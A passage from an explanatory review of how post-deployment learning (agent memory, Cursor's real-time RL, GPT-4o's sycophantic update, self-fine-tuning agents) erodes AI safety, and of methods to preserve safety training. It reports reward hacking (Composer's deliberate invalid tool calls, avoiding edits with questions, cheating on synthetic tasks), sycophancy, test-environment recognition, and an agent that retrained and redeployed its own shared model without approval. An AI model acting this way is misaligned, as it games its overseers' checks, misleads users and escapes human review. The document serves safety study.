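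*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows why experiments also need to control for time. An agent worked through 1,867 emails from an Enron employee's mailbox as the company approached collapse. Violations, such as leaks of private information, accumulated as the emails became more sensitive, but they also accumulated for an agent without memory.

To separate the two causes, the researchers saved copies of the memory at different sizes and gave each copy the same 40 requests. They counted a violation only if the agent behaved safely without the memory and they could trace the unsafe content to something stored in it. For most of the eight memory designs they tested, violations still rose as the memory grew. Shuffling the past interactions did not remove the trend, so the amount of stored content mattered more than its order.

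In a second experiment, Al-Tawaha and colleagues kept one risky note fixed and surrounded it with up to 20,000 tokens of routine developer notes. Agents exposed passwords and other credentials more often as the surrounding text grew, in all seven combinations of model and platform. This may be consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding about length, because their padding replaced only three short lessons and such a small increase may be harmless. The developer notes also often mentioned configurations and services, which may have made handling credentials seem routine.

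Starting a new session tests whether a change lasts beyond one conversation. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents cheated on it if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had not. When a new agent had only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared.

Notes had far more influence in *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026). During minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, users told agents to stop asking for confirmation. The agents wrote their own notes, which the researchers loaded into new sessions with high-stakes tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions less than 1% of the time without memory and about 80% of the time with its notes. With notes, the rate was 49% to 58% for Opus 4.7, about 16% for Opus 4.8 and about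 5% for Fable 5.

The form of the memory also mattered. When Sonnet 4.6 received the original conversation instead of its own note, its unsafe rate was about 33%. In writing the note, the model had often turned permission for one chore into a general rule. Liang and colleagues found that 69% to 94% of the Claude models' notes stated a standing rule, but only 15% of GPT-5.6's did. Vaid's agents ran on a version of GPT-5.6, which may explain why Vaid found so little carryover.

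So the changes can last, but only while the text does.

### How much control does text memory give?

An operator can read a text memory, delete from it and limit its size, but each of these helps less than one might expect.

A reviewer reading the notes would catch a rule such as "never ask for confirmation". But when Liang and colleagues had a language model rate how broad each note was, agents with narrow-looking notes still took unsafe actions 79.1% of the time, compared with 86.0% for those with the broadest notes. Many of Zhao and colleagues' lessons would be even harder to catch, since few reviewers would object to advice about working step by step.

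Deletion works if the operator knows what to delete and where the copies are, but a lesson may also have shaped a tool or another agent's notes. Marking an entry as bad is a weak substitute. Vaid found that cheats still spread after being rejected, but did not test whether removing them from the record would stop the spread.

The evidence for limiting memory is better. In Al-Tawaha and colleagues' simulated office work, agents with memory restricted to recent interactions committed violations on 10% to 20% of requests, and the rate did not rise over time. Agents whose memory searched more widely reached 30% to 50%. The researchers had chosen requests that were likely to cause trouble, so the difference between designs is more informative than the rates. However, an agent with a short memory also forgets useful things.

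An operator can also check the memories an agent retrieves before the agent responds. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the people and details in a request with those in the retrieved memories. It caught 97.0% of violations in a simulated medical office and 98.4% in a university registrar's office, but judging by its other scores, roughly half of its alarms were false. If the agent answers without its memory after an alarm, a false alarm only removes the help that the memory would have given.

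## Models retrained while in service

An operator can delete a bad note from an agent's memory, but some companies train what they learn from users into a model's weights while the product is in use. One of the most detailed public accounts comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models. Cursor has retrained two of these models on programmers' reactions, releasing new versions several times a day.

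### Learning from accepted suggestions

Cursor started with Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor wanted it to show fewer suggestions that people would reject. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a simple reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer will accept, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

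0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.15 if it has a 40% chance of acceptance and −0.15 if it has a 10% chance, so the model should show the first and withhold the second. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the suggestion's size.

To raise the average reward J, Cursor uses a standard formula called the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) · ∇log π_θ(a | s)]

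Here s is the state of the programmer's code, a is the model's action, R is the reward, π_θ(a | s) is the probability the model gave that action, and E is the average over many requests. A step in this direction makes rewarded actions more likely and penalized ones less likely.

The formula holds only if the current version of the model produced the actions. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before it can calculate the next update. When Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote their account, releasing a new version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

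The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, which implies that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Programmers benefited mainly by seeing fewer suggestions they didn't want.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

In March 2026, Cursor announced that it was applying a similar method to Composer, a much larger model that edits files and runs commands. The company usually trains such models on simulated coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the work. Training on real use avoids the need to simulate either. Each cycle has four steps:

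1. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, and Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
2. Cursor calculates from the rewards how to adjust all of the model's weights.
3. Cursor runs the updated model through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that it has not become significantly worse.
4. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new checkpoint, whose users supply the data for the next cycle.

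The whole process takes about five hours, which keeps the training data close to the model's current behavior. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues warn that older data would increase the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps.

They also want to tailor Composer to particular organizations by training on those organizations' interactions. Each tailored version would need its own tests, because a result for the shared model might not apply to it.

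### What the reported gains measure

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, in which different users get different versions at the same time. The company reports three changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages from users | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

Cursor gives no starting levels or sample sizes, so it is hard to judge how large or certain the improvements are. For example, if 80% of edits had stayed in the code before, a relative increase of 2.28% would raise the share to 81.8%.

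All three figures concern usefulness and speed. The company reports no measurement of refusals or the security of the resulting code. The first two figures are also similar to the signals Composer trains on, so an improvement in them mainly confirms that the training worked as intended and can't reveal a harmful behavior that users like.

The tests before each release are a more independent check, but they could miss a gradual decline like the one Shao and colleagues saw in a self-trained model if Cursor compares each version only with the one before it. A five-hour cycle allows up to 33 releases a week, so if each release lowered the refusal rate by 0.3 percentage points, the total drop could reach about ten points in a week.

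A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. Federico Cassano, Composer 2's research lead, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model sometimes recognizes a simulated environment and then tries tricks that have earned it rewards there. Cassano was talking about training and gave no figures, but tests before release may have the same problem if they also use simulated tasks.

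### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two cases in which Composer's training led to reward hacking.

The first involved tool calls, the commands a model issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer therefore never received a penalty for invalid calls, and it learned to issue them deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task.

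Under Tab's simple reward, this would be advantageous because an attempt with a 10% chance of success receives −0.15 on average, while a discarded example receives nothing. Training could favor the broken call even though no example ever rewarded it, because each penalty makes an honest attempt less likely. The probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1, so the alternatives, including the broken call, become more likely.

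Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues do not explain how the company discovered it.

In the second case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, so Cursor did not want to eliminate them. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask instead of edit never reversed, and the share of responses containing edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the rate of edits.

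The right penalty for a question is hard to set. Suppose an edit with chance of success p scores p − 0.25, as in Tab's example, and a question scores −0.10. Editing then scores higher than asking whenever the chance of success is above 15%, so the model would make many edits that it expected to fail. With no penalty, it would ask a question whenever the chance was below 25%. The best setting depends on how much harm a bad edit does, which varies by project.

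Both cases made Composer less useful, but neither involved it complying with a harmful request. They still matter for alignment because they show how quickly a model can learn to exploit a detail in how the company collects or scores its data.

### Would users expose a harmful change?

Cursor acknowledges that real-time training increases the risk of reward hacking but argues that it also makes cheating harder to hide. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want working software and will object to the cheating, so each attempt effectively becomes a bug report. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues add that if the reward accurately captures what users want, a model that earns more of it is better by definition.

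That condition failed in both of their own cases. The reward for avoiding a difficult task was too high, and users did not want the result. They also do not credit users with finding either problem. This is understandable for the clarifying questions, because each one might have seemed reasonable to the person who received it. Only someone who could see the rate across all users would have noticed that edits were disappearing.

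Monitoring can also expose cheating when there are no users. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how a later version cheated on synthetic tasks that required rebuilding deleted features. In one task, it found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover the description of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an outside company's API. Cursor found these cheats by using AI agents to monitor the training. The episode supports Cursor's point that cheating can score well in a simulation, but also suggests that good monitoring matters more than the presence of users.

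User reactions are most informative about faults that cause trouble right away, such as code that doesn't run, and much less informative about security flaws in code that works. The programmer would probably keep an edit with such a flaw, the model would earn a reward, and an attacker might find the flaw months later. Composer currently receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent but more informative as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result. That may reveal faults that don't show up in a single edit, but it won't reveal a flaw that neither the user nor the tests can detect.

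Users may even reward some harmful behavior. Someone who asks for malicious software will be dissatisfied with a refusal and will keep code that works, while the people it harms have no part in the feedback. A user with good intentions may also prefer an agent that skips confirmation steps or overrides a security check, until something goes wrong. Agents with memories of high ratings have made similar mistakes without any change to their weights. Cursor has not reported any of these harms in Composer, but its published measurements would not detect them.

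### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

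OpenAI's April update to GPT-4o was a planned release rather than continual learning. The company had issued five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. It trains these updates with a combination of rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

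An invented example shows how an extra reward can change which answer wins. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the original reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight of w and the original reward has the remaining 1 − w, the honest answer wins by

0.2(1 − w) − 0.4w = 0.2 − 0.6w

Training favors the honest answer as long as w is below one third. Above that, it favors the flattering answer, even though the honest one still gets a higher score from the original reward.

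Besides the user ratings, the update included changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift. A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had given a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

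### What OpenAI's tests missed

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, including tests of the model's behavior, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it.

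The trial with users was a poor check on this problem because it relied on ratings, preferences and patterns of use. If people rate flattery highly, a flattering model will score well both in training and in a trial that uses the same kind of rating. The measures in Cursor's A/B test have the same limitation.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. The company gave more weight to the favorable numbers and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

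The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

Users' ratings helped train the model to flatter, but their complaints helped reveal the problem after the release. This partly supports Cursor's argument, since public use exposed within days what the tests had missed. But the complaints came through a different channel from the ratings, and a system that learned only from ratings could have kept learning to flatter.

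OpenAI promised to treat behavior and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is an expert's impression rather than a number. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to consider an extra trial with volunteers before some releases. Such checks would be hard to fit into Composer's five-hour cycle, which leaves little time for people to try each new version and form an impression.

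Frequent releases also make it harder to undo a mistake. OpenAI needed about three days to recognize the problem, and it had an obvious earlier version to restore. Composer could go through 14 checkpoints in three days, and Cursor would have to work out which one introduced the fault.

### What is known about Tay

Commentators often cite Tay, a chatbot Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016, as an early example of a system that users corrupted. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay began repeating offensive statements within hours and later generated its own. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Microsoft shut Tay down and apologized in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016).

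This does not establish how Tay learned, or whether its weights changed. A program can repeat a user's words without learning anything, and it can produce new offensive text by drawing on earlier messages. Tay is therefore good evidence that hostile users can quickly make a public chatbot behave badly, but weak evidence about the effects of retraining a model while it is in use.

### An agent that replaced its own model

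At Cursor and OpenAI, people decided that the model should change. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, by the AI security company Irregular, describes a September 2026 experiment in which an AI agent made that decision without being asked. Irregular studied an open-weights model, which anyone can download and modify, running on an organization's own computers.

The same model had two jobs. One copy powered a coding agent, and another powered an application that the agent maintained. Both copies loaded their weights from one shared checkpoint. The application translated ordinary requests into kelp, a query language that Irregular had invented. For example, when a user asked it to subtract 1.09 from a rating and put the result in a new column, it was supposed to write a one-line kelp command that did this.

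At first, the application answered none of the test questions about kelp correctly. Irregular told the coding agent that users were getting incorrect answers and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The instructions did not mention training, changing weights or deploying a model, but the agent had access to everything it needed for those steps, along with the application's code and some evaluation tools.

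The agent traced the wrong answers to the shared model, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version. This changed both the application and the model that every future copy of the coding agent would use.

Irregular found that an agent's decision to propose fine-tuning depended strongly on its abilities and surroundings. Agents were more likely to propose it when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when Irregular provided a clear way to fix the application without changing the model. Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they were less reliable at carrying out the whole update.

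*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) gave open models access to their own weights and found that success depended on a model's abilities. A model with 27 billion parameters edited its weights and improved its accuracy by 6.6 points, while smaller models made no edit or damaged themselves. The experiment did not measure safety, and it does not show whether a model would change itself during unrelated work.

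### What the replacement model lost and learned

Irregular also demonstrated two side effects of this kind of update. In one test, the new model lost a refusal behavior that the old one had learned. In another, the model learned sensitive information during training and could later reproduce it without access to the source. Because the services shared one model, both changes reached every application and coding agent that used it.

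The loss of refusal is consistent with earlier evidence that training on harmless examples can weaken safety training. The effect could be more serious in the coding agent than in the application, because a coding agent can run commands and change files.

Deleting the original source would not remove the sensitive information from the new weights, so the operator would have to withdraw those weights from every service that uses them.

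Irregular built the experiment to test whether this could happen, so it does not show how often it does. Because the language was invented, the model could not have known it, which gave the agent an unusually good reason to consider training. The agent also had access to both the weights and the system that deploys models, which many organizations would not allow. The refusal test covered only one learned behavior, so it does not show that the model lost its safety training in general.

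Still, each of the agent's permissions was normal for someone maintaining an AI system. Irregular is concerned that a company may allow both training and deployment without ever deciding that an agent may combine them to replace a shared model.

### Updates with and without a review

The main difference between these systems is what happens between a change to the weights and its release.

| System | What starts an update | What happens before release |
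|---|---|---|
| Composer | A cycle of about five hours | Cursor runs a set of tests |
| GPT-4o in April 2025 | A decision by OpenAI | OpenAI runs tests, asks experts and tries the model on some users |
| Irregular's agent | The agent's own choice of repair | Nobody has to approve the new model |

Some systems release an update first and test it later. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the method that Cursor used for Tab. If a user doesn't press Tab to accept a suggestion within ten seconds, or makes a different edit, the system records a rejection. This can count a good suggestion as rejected when the programmer has only paused to answer the phone. The system trains on this feedback and immediately sends the updated model back to users; the paper lists validation as a later step.

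Testing a model before release can stop a fault from reaching anyone, while testing it afterward can only limit how long the fault lasts. But a review protects only against the problems it is designed to detect. GPT-4o went through more checks than the other systems in the table, yet its sycophancy still reached users because no required test measured it and OpenAI overruled the people who had noticed something wrong.

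An automated test can also become part of what a system optimizes. If Irregular's agent had been responsible for both the repair and its approval, it could have chosen a test of kelp accuracy, passed it and released a model that had lost its refusal behavior. Irregular recommends one control on whether an agent may change a model and a separate one on how the organization evaluates and approves the result. The operator has to enforce the second control in the deployment system, because an agent that can deploy a model directly can bypass a review that exists only as a written policy.

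## Protecting a language model's safety training during updates

An operator can reject an updated model that no longer refuses harmful requests, but then loses everything useful the model learned in that update. Researchers have looked for ways to prevent the damage to safety training or repair it before release. Most of their experiments cover a single round of fine-tuning on a dataset with known answers, and the longest in this section cover five or six rounds. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are about safety, not accuracy.

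### Penalizing changes in the model's outputs

An operator can add a term to the loss that grows as the updated model's outputs depart from those of a trusted reference model:

L = L_task + γ·D(p‖q)

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y))

Here p(y) is the reference model's probability for output y, q(y) is the updated model's probability for the same output, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which RDumb++ uses to detect sudden changes in a classifier.

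Suppose the reference model refuses a request with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1. If the updated model refuses with probability 0.6, the penalty is D = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. If it refuses with probability 0.3, D is about 0.79, so halving the chance of a refusal more than triples the penalty.

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this penalty on a sequence of updates. They trained three models on everyday instructions, then on grade-school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives the ASR, averaged over the four stages and three runs.

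| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| KL penalty on outputs | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Penalty on moving important weights | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Separate update directions for each task | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Training only on examples with moderate gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

The KL penalty made almost no difference to safety, and the models' average task accuracy was about the same as without it or slightly higher. The weight penalty, which works like EATA's anchor for classifiers, helped one model a lot and the other two only a little.

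A related penalty worked much better in a single round of training. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 2 7B to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned it on 5,000 mathematics problems. Without protection, its ASR rose to 66.0%. When they penalized changes in the activity of the model's last hidden layer, the ASR was 2.7%, but mathematics accuracy was 20.4%, compared with 24.8% without the penalty. The protection held when 10% of the training data was harmful, but at 20% the ASR rose to 55.6%. The penalty compares the original and fine-tuned models on the user's own data, so whoever supplies the data influences what the penalty protects.

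The choice of reference model matters over a long sequence of updates. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) combines several protections, including a KL penalty that compares each new model with the one just before it. In the example above, if the chance of refusal falls from 0.9 to 0.6 in one update, the penalty is 0.23. If it falls in three equal steps and the reference moves each time, the three penalties total only 0.08. A fixed reference would penalize the full change, but it would also resist changes that the operator wants.

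### Mixing safety examples into each update

Another approach is to keep a set of harmful requests with suitable refusals and include some in every update, so that the loss rises if the model stops refusing. A variant called dark experience replay also stores the safe model's logits for each request and trains the updated model to reproduce them.

Alssum and colleagues added 250 safety examples to their 5,000 mathematics problems, and this replay kept the attack success rate (ASR) at 0.5%. When harmful examples made up 10% of the user's data, the ASR was 2.3%, and at 30% it was only 4.8%. Using 50 safety examples instead of 250 was nearly as effective.

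Replay lowered math accuracy from 24.8% to 22.0%. The model also became too cautious. After training on the data that was 10% harmful, it refused 14.4% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 1.3% for the unprotected model and 3.0% for the one with the hidden-layer penalty.

Those results come from one round of training. Guo, Wu and Yiu tracked Llama 2 7B Chat through five rounds, on medicine, law, programming, finance and science. Their safety score averages how often the model refuses harmful requests, its truthfulness and its freedom from social bias.

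| Method | Start | 1 update | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety examples in each update | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

Mixing in safety examples roughly halved the rate of decline. The model trained with them still lost nine points after one update, which an operator might have accepted, and a total of 40 after five. The test used plain mixing without stored logits, so it does not show how dark experience replay would do over the same sequence.

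### Removing the part of an update that affects safety

SafeAnchor's main protection is projection, which removes the part of each gradient that points along directions important for safety. If g is the gradient and the columns of V are the safety directions, each with length 1 and at right angles to the others, the new gradient is

g′ = g − VVᵀg

For example, if a model has two weights, a gradient of (2, 1) and one safety direction, (0.6, 0.8), the gradient's component along that direction is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from the gradient leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along the safety direction. The model can still learn, but only from this remaining part of the gradient.

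Guo, Wu and Yiu find the safety directions using 500 examples that include refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. For each example, they calculate how a small change in each trainable weight would affect the probability of the right answer, then look for the directions where these effects are concentrated. About eight directions per layer accounted for 90% of the variation.

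Strict projection raised the safety score after three updates from 43.6 to 79.6, but lowered the average score on medicine, law and programming from 62.7 to 58.3. Relaxing it in layers that matter less for safety raised the safety score to 82.4 and the average subject score to 60.8. With all its protections, SafeAnchor scored 85.2 on safety and 61.4 on the subjects, so it learned almost as much as the unprotected model.

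The safety directions shift as the model is updated. Guo, Wu and Yiu obtained a final safety score of 85.2 when they recalculated the directions after each update, and 80.1 when they did not. *RefusalGuard* similarly reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on only ten harmful examples shifted the internal directions associated with refusal.

The optimizer can also undo some of the projection, so the formula doesn't guarantee that the actual update avoids the safety direction. SafeAnchor trains with AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight separately. If it rescaled (0.8, −0.6) to (1, −1), the step would again have a component of −0.2 along the safety direction.

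A milder version projects the gradient only when it conflicts with a gradient calculated from stored safety examples. In Alssum and colleagues' mathematics experiment, this kept the attack success rate (ASR) at 0.9% on clean data but lowered accuracy by about two points. With 10% harmful data, the ASR was 16.6%, much higher than with replay. Harmful examples teach the opposite of the safety examples, so the two gradients conflict much more often.

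### Freezing selected layers

Freezing is a simpler restriction. The operator chooses some layers and sets their gradients to zero. This needs no safety examples during training and reduces the computation each update needs, but the frozen layers can't learn anything new.

Freezing layers protects safety only if those layers contain the weights that safety depends on. In the two-weight example, freezing the first weight turns the gradient (2, 1) into (0, 1), which still has a component of 0.8 along the safety direction. Freezing the first weight would remove the whole component only if the safety direction involved no other weight.

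Neither Bach and colleagues nor Guo, Wu and Yiu included layer freezing in their main comparisons, but SafeAnchor's unprotected baseline indirectly shows that leaving most of a model unchanged is not enough to preserve its safety training. The baseline trained LoRA add-ons only in the model's attention layers. The feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights, never changed, yet the safety score fell from 91.4 to 24.9.

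Bach and colleagues offer some evidence about which layers to freeze. They compared the gradients of individual training examples with the direction from the aligned model back to its weights before alignment. Larger gradients pointed slightly more in that direction in the last layer, but not in the middle layers. The correlations were modest, between 0.18 and 0.41. The parts of the last layer involved also differed between Qwen and Llama, so an operator would probably need to choose what to freeze separately for each model.

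### Leaving out the most disruptive examples

The best method in Bach and colleagues' comparison filters the data instead of changing the update. For each batch, it calculates the size of each example's gradient, then trains on the 20% of examples whose gradient sizes are closest to the median. Examples with large gradients did the most damage to safety. Many asked for very short answers, such as a single label, while the aligned model tended to write long ones.

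Training on fewer examples explains only part of the benefit, because selecting examples at random left Qwen2.5 7B with an attack success rate of 31.1%, compared with 10.2% for this method. The filtered Qwen model also did slightly better on its tasks than the unprotected one (60.9% against 59.1%), while Llama did about equally well with or without filtering. The main drawback was that the method required 51% more computation.

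The method needs no safety examples, which is an advantage for a system that learns from a stream of data. But an attacker could look for harmful examples whose gradients look ordinary and so get past the filter, just as adversarial images can get past a filter that removes uncertain predictions. The experiments used only harmless training data, so they don't show how well the filter would resist such an attack.

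### Repeating safety training after an update

An operator can also let an update weaken the model's safety training and then retrain the model. SafeAnchor tests the model on 200 harmful requests after each update, and if the refusal rate has fallen below 95% of its original level, it trains the model for 200 steps on a mixture of safety examples and the current task. This retraining was needed after about one in five updates and added 1.5 points to the final safety score. Doubling the number of steps raised the safety score by another 0.2 points but lowered the task score by 0.4 points.

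Retraining often seems to work. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested each of 12 kinds of corrective training on models made misaligned by each of 12 kinds of fine-tuning, and most combinations left little misalignment. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, however, the repaired model was still slightly less safe than before it trained itself.

A repaired model can also keep a problem that standard tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on programs with hidden security flaws, which made it give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. They then trained it on 10,000 ordinary, helpful conversations, and misaligned answers to the standard questions almost disappeared. When the prompt also asked for the answer as a Python string, a format resembling the flawed programs, the rate was about ten times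 as high, though still only 0.41%.

The difference was much larger when the two kinds of data were mixed in one round. After training on 20% flawed code and 80% ordinary conversations, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for a Python string. Retraining afterward worked better than mixing in this experiment, but both models would have passed a test that used only ordinary questions. An operator should therefore also test a model with prompts that resemble its training data.

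Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026), on using AI to automate this kind of training, says that Anthropic did not test whether the alignment gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A model that keeps learning after deployment would undergo that kind of further training.

### Using adaptation to make an answer safer

Adaptation can also strengthen safety. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, adjust the prompt and leave the model's weights alone. Before a language model processes a prompt, it converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Their method changes these numbers slightly:

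1. The model answers the prompt, and OpenAI's moderation service scores the answer from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories of harm. The method uses the highest score.
2. If that score is at least 0.1, the method makes several copies of the embeddings, adds different random noise to each, and has the model answer every copy.
3. It compares the scores to estimate which changes reduce harm, then moves the original embeddings a small step in that direction.
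4. It repeats this until the score falls below 0.1, for up to ten rounds.

The estimate averages the following quantity over the noisy copies:

[(h(X + μU) − h(X)) / μ]·U

X holds the original embeddings, U is the random noise, μ sets the size of the noise and h is the harm score of the resulting answer. For example, if raising one number in an embedding by 0.05 lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.50, the estimated slope is −2, so the method raises that number. The changes are so small that each embedding stays closest to its original token, and the prompt would look the same to a person.

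The moderation service flagged 218 of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to 2,000 jailbreak prompts before the adjustment and none after it. Flagged answers also fell to zero for three other models, and from 278 to 59 for Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model. The adjustment took 12 to 28 seconds per prompt on average, depending on the model.

The absence of flagged answers is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because the same service guides the adjustment and scores the result. The method continues until the service gives a low score, so success mainly shows that it found an answer this service doesn't flag, and a different service might still flag it. The tests also covered only the first 128 tokens of each answer. An operator could get zero flagged answers more simply by withholding every answer the service flags, although the user would then get no answer.

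The method keeps nothing from one prompt to the next, so it can't cause drift, and an operator could add it to a model that is learning in some other way. But Saglam and Kalogerias did not test it on such a model, and they say it amplifies existing safety training and can't fully replace that training. It may therefore work worst on a model that has lost most of its refusals.

### Treating alignment as something to keep learning

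The methods so far try to preserve what a model learned in its original safety training. Continual preference alignment assumes that the model will need to learn new preferences too, for instance when it moves into medicine or when social norms change. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LifeAlign*, train a model on pairs of answers, one better than the other, from a sequence of datasets. The loss for each pair is

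L = −(1 − s)² ln s

where s, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the model already favors the better answer. Direct preference optimization, the standard method, uses only −ln s. The extra factor is 0.01 when s is 0.9 and 0.81 when s is 0.1, so the model learns mostly from pairs it gets wrong and barely changes what it already does well.

LifeAlign also replays some pairs from earlier datasets. After each round, it halves the part of the weight change that lies along the same directions as the changes from previous rounds, to avoid overwriting what the model learned before.

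Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on six datasets in a row, covering instructions, helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. The final model's answers, scored by a language model, averaged 57.4, compared with 39.7 after ordinary sequential training and 57.0 after training on all six datasets together. Scores on earlier skills rose by an average of 1.3 points after training on later datasets, whereas they fell by 9.2 with ordinary sequential training.

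LifeAlign learned as well as a model trained on everything at once, but it requires storing old data, which Li and colleagues acknowledge raises privacy concerns. They measured the judge's scores and how closely the answers matched reference texts, but not how often the model refused harmful requests. Its average scores could stay high even if it refused fewer of them.

LifeAlign also depends on someone choosing the better answer in each pair. If a deployed system based these choices on users' ratings, it could learn to flatter people, as GPT-4o did, and LifeAlign would then help it keep that habit.

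### From a few updates to an endless stream

None of these experiments resembles a deployed system that learns from all its users. The training data came with correct answers or preferences, the researchers knew when one task ended and the next began, and the task sequences were short. Guo, Wu and Yiu call a rigorous study of five or more rounds an open problem.

Even SafeAnchor lost about two points of safety per update, with no sign of leveling off. At that rate, a model updated every five hours, as Composer is, would lose about 40 points after 20 updates, or about four days. The comparison is rough because each SafeAnchor update took more than 900 gradient steps on a new subject, and Composer's updates may reduce safety by less or more.

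The time each protection takes also limits where an operator can use it. On a model with 7 billion parameters, SafeAnchor needed about 12 minutes per update to find the safety directions and five to test refusals. That would fit easily into a five-hour cycle but not into test-time training, where a user is waiting for an answer. If the system resets after every answer, though, each update starts from the same source model, so the operator could find the safety directions once and reuse them. The operator could also run the perplexity test for updated weights before the model answers.

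Hostile data is a harder problem. Alssum and colleagues included harmful examples, but only in a single round, and these were openly harmful requests with harmful answers. An attacker would try to make the data look ordinary. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

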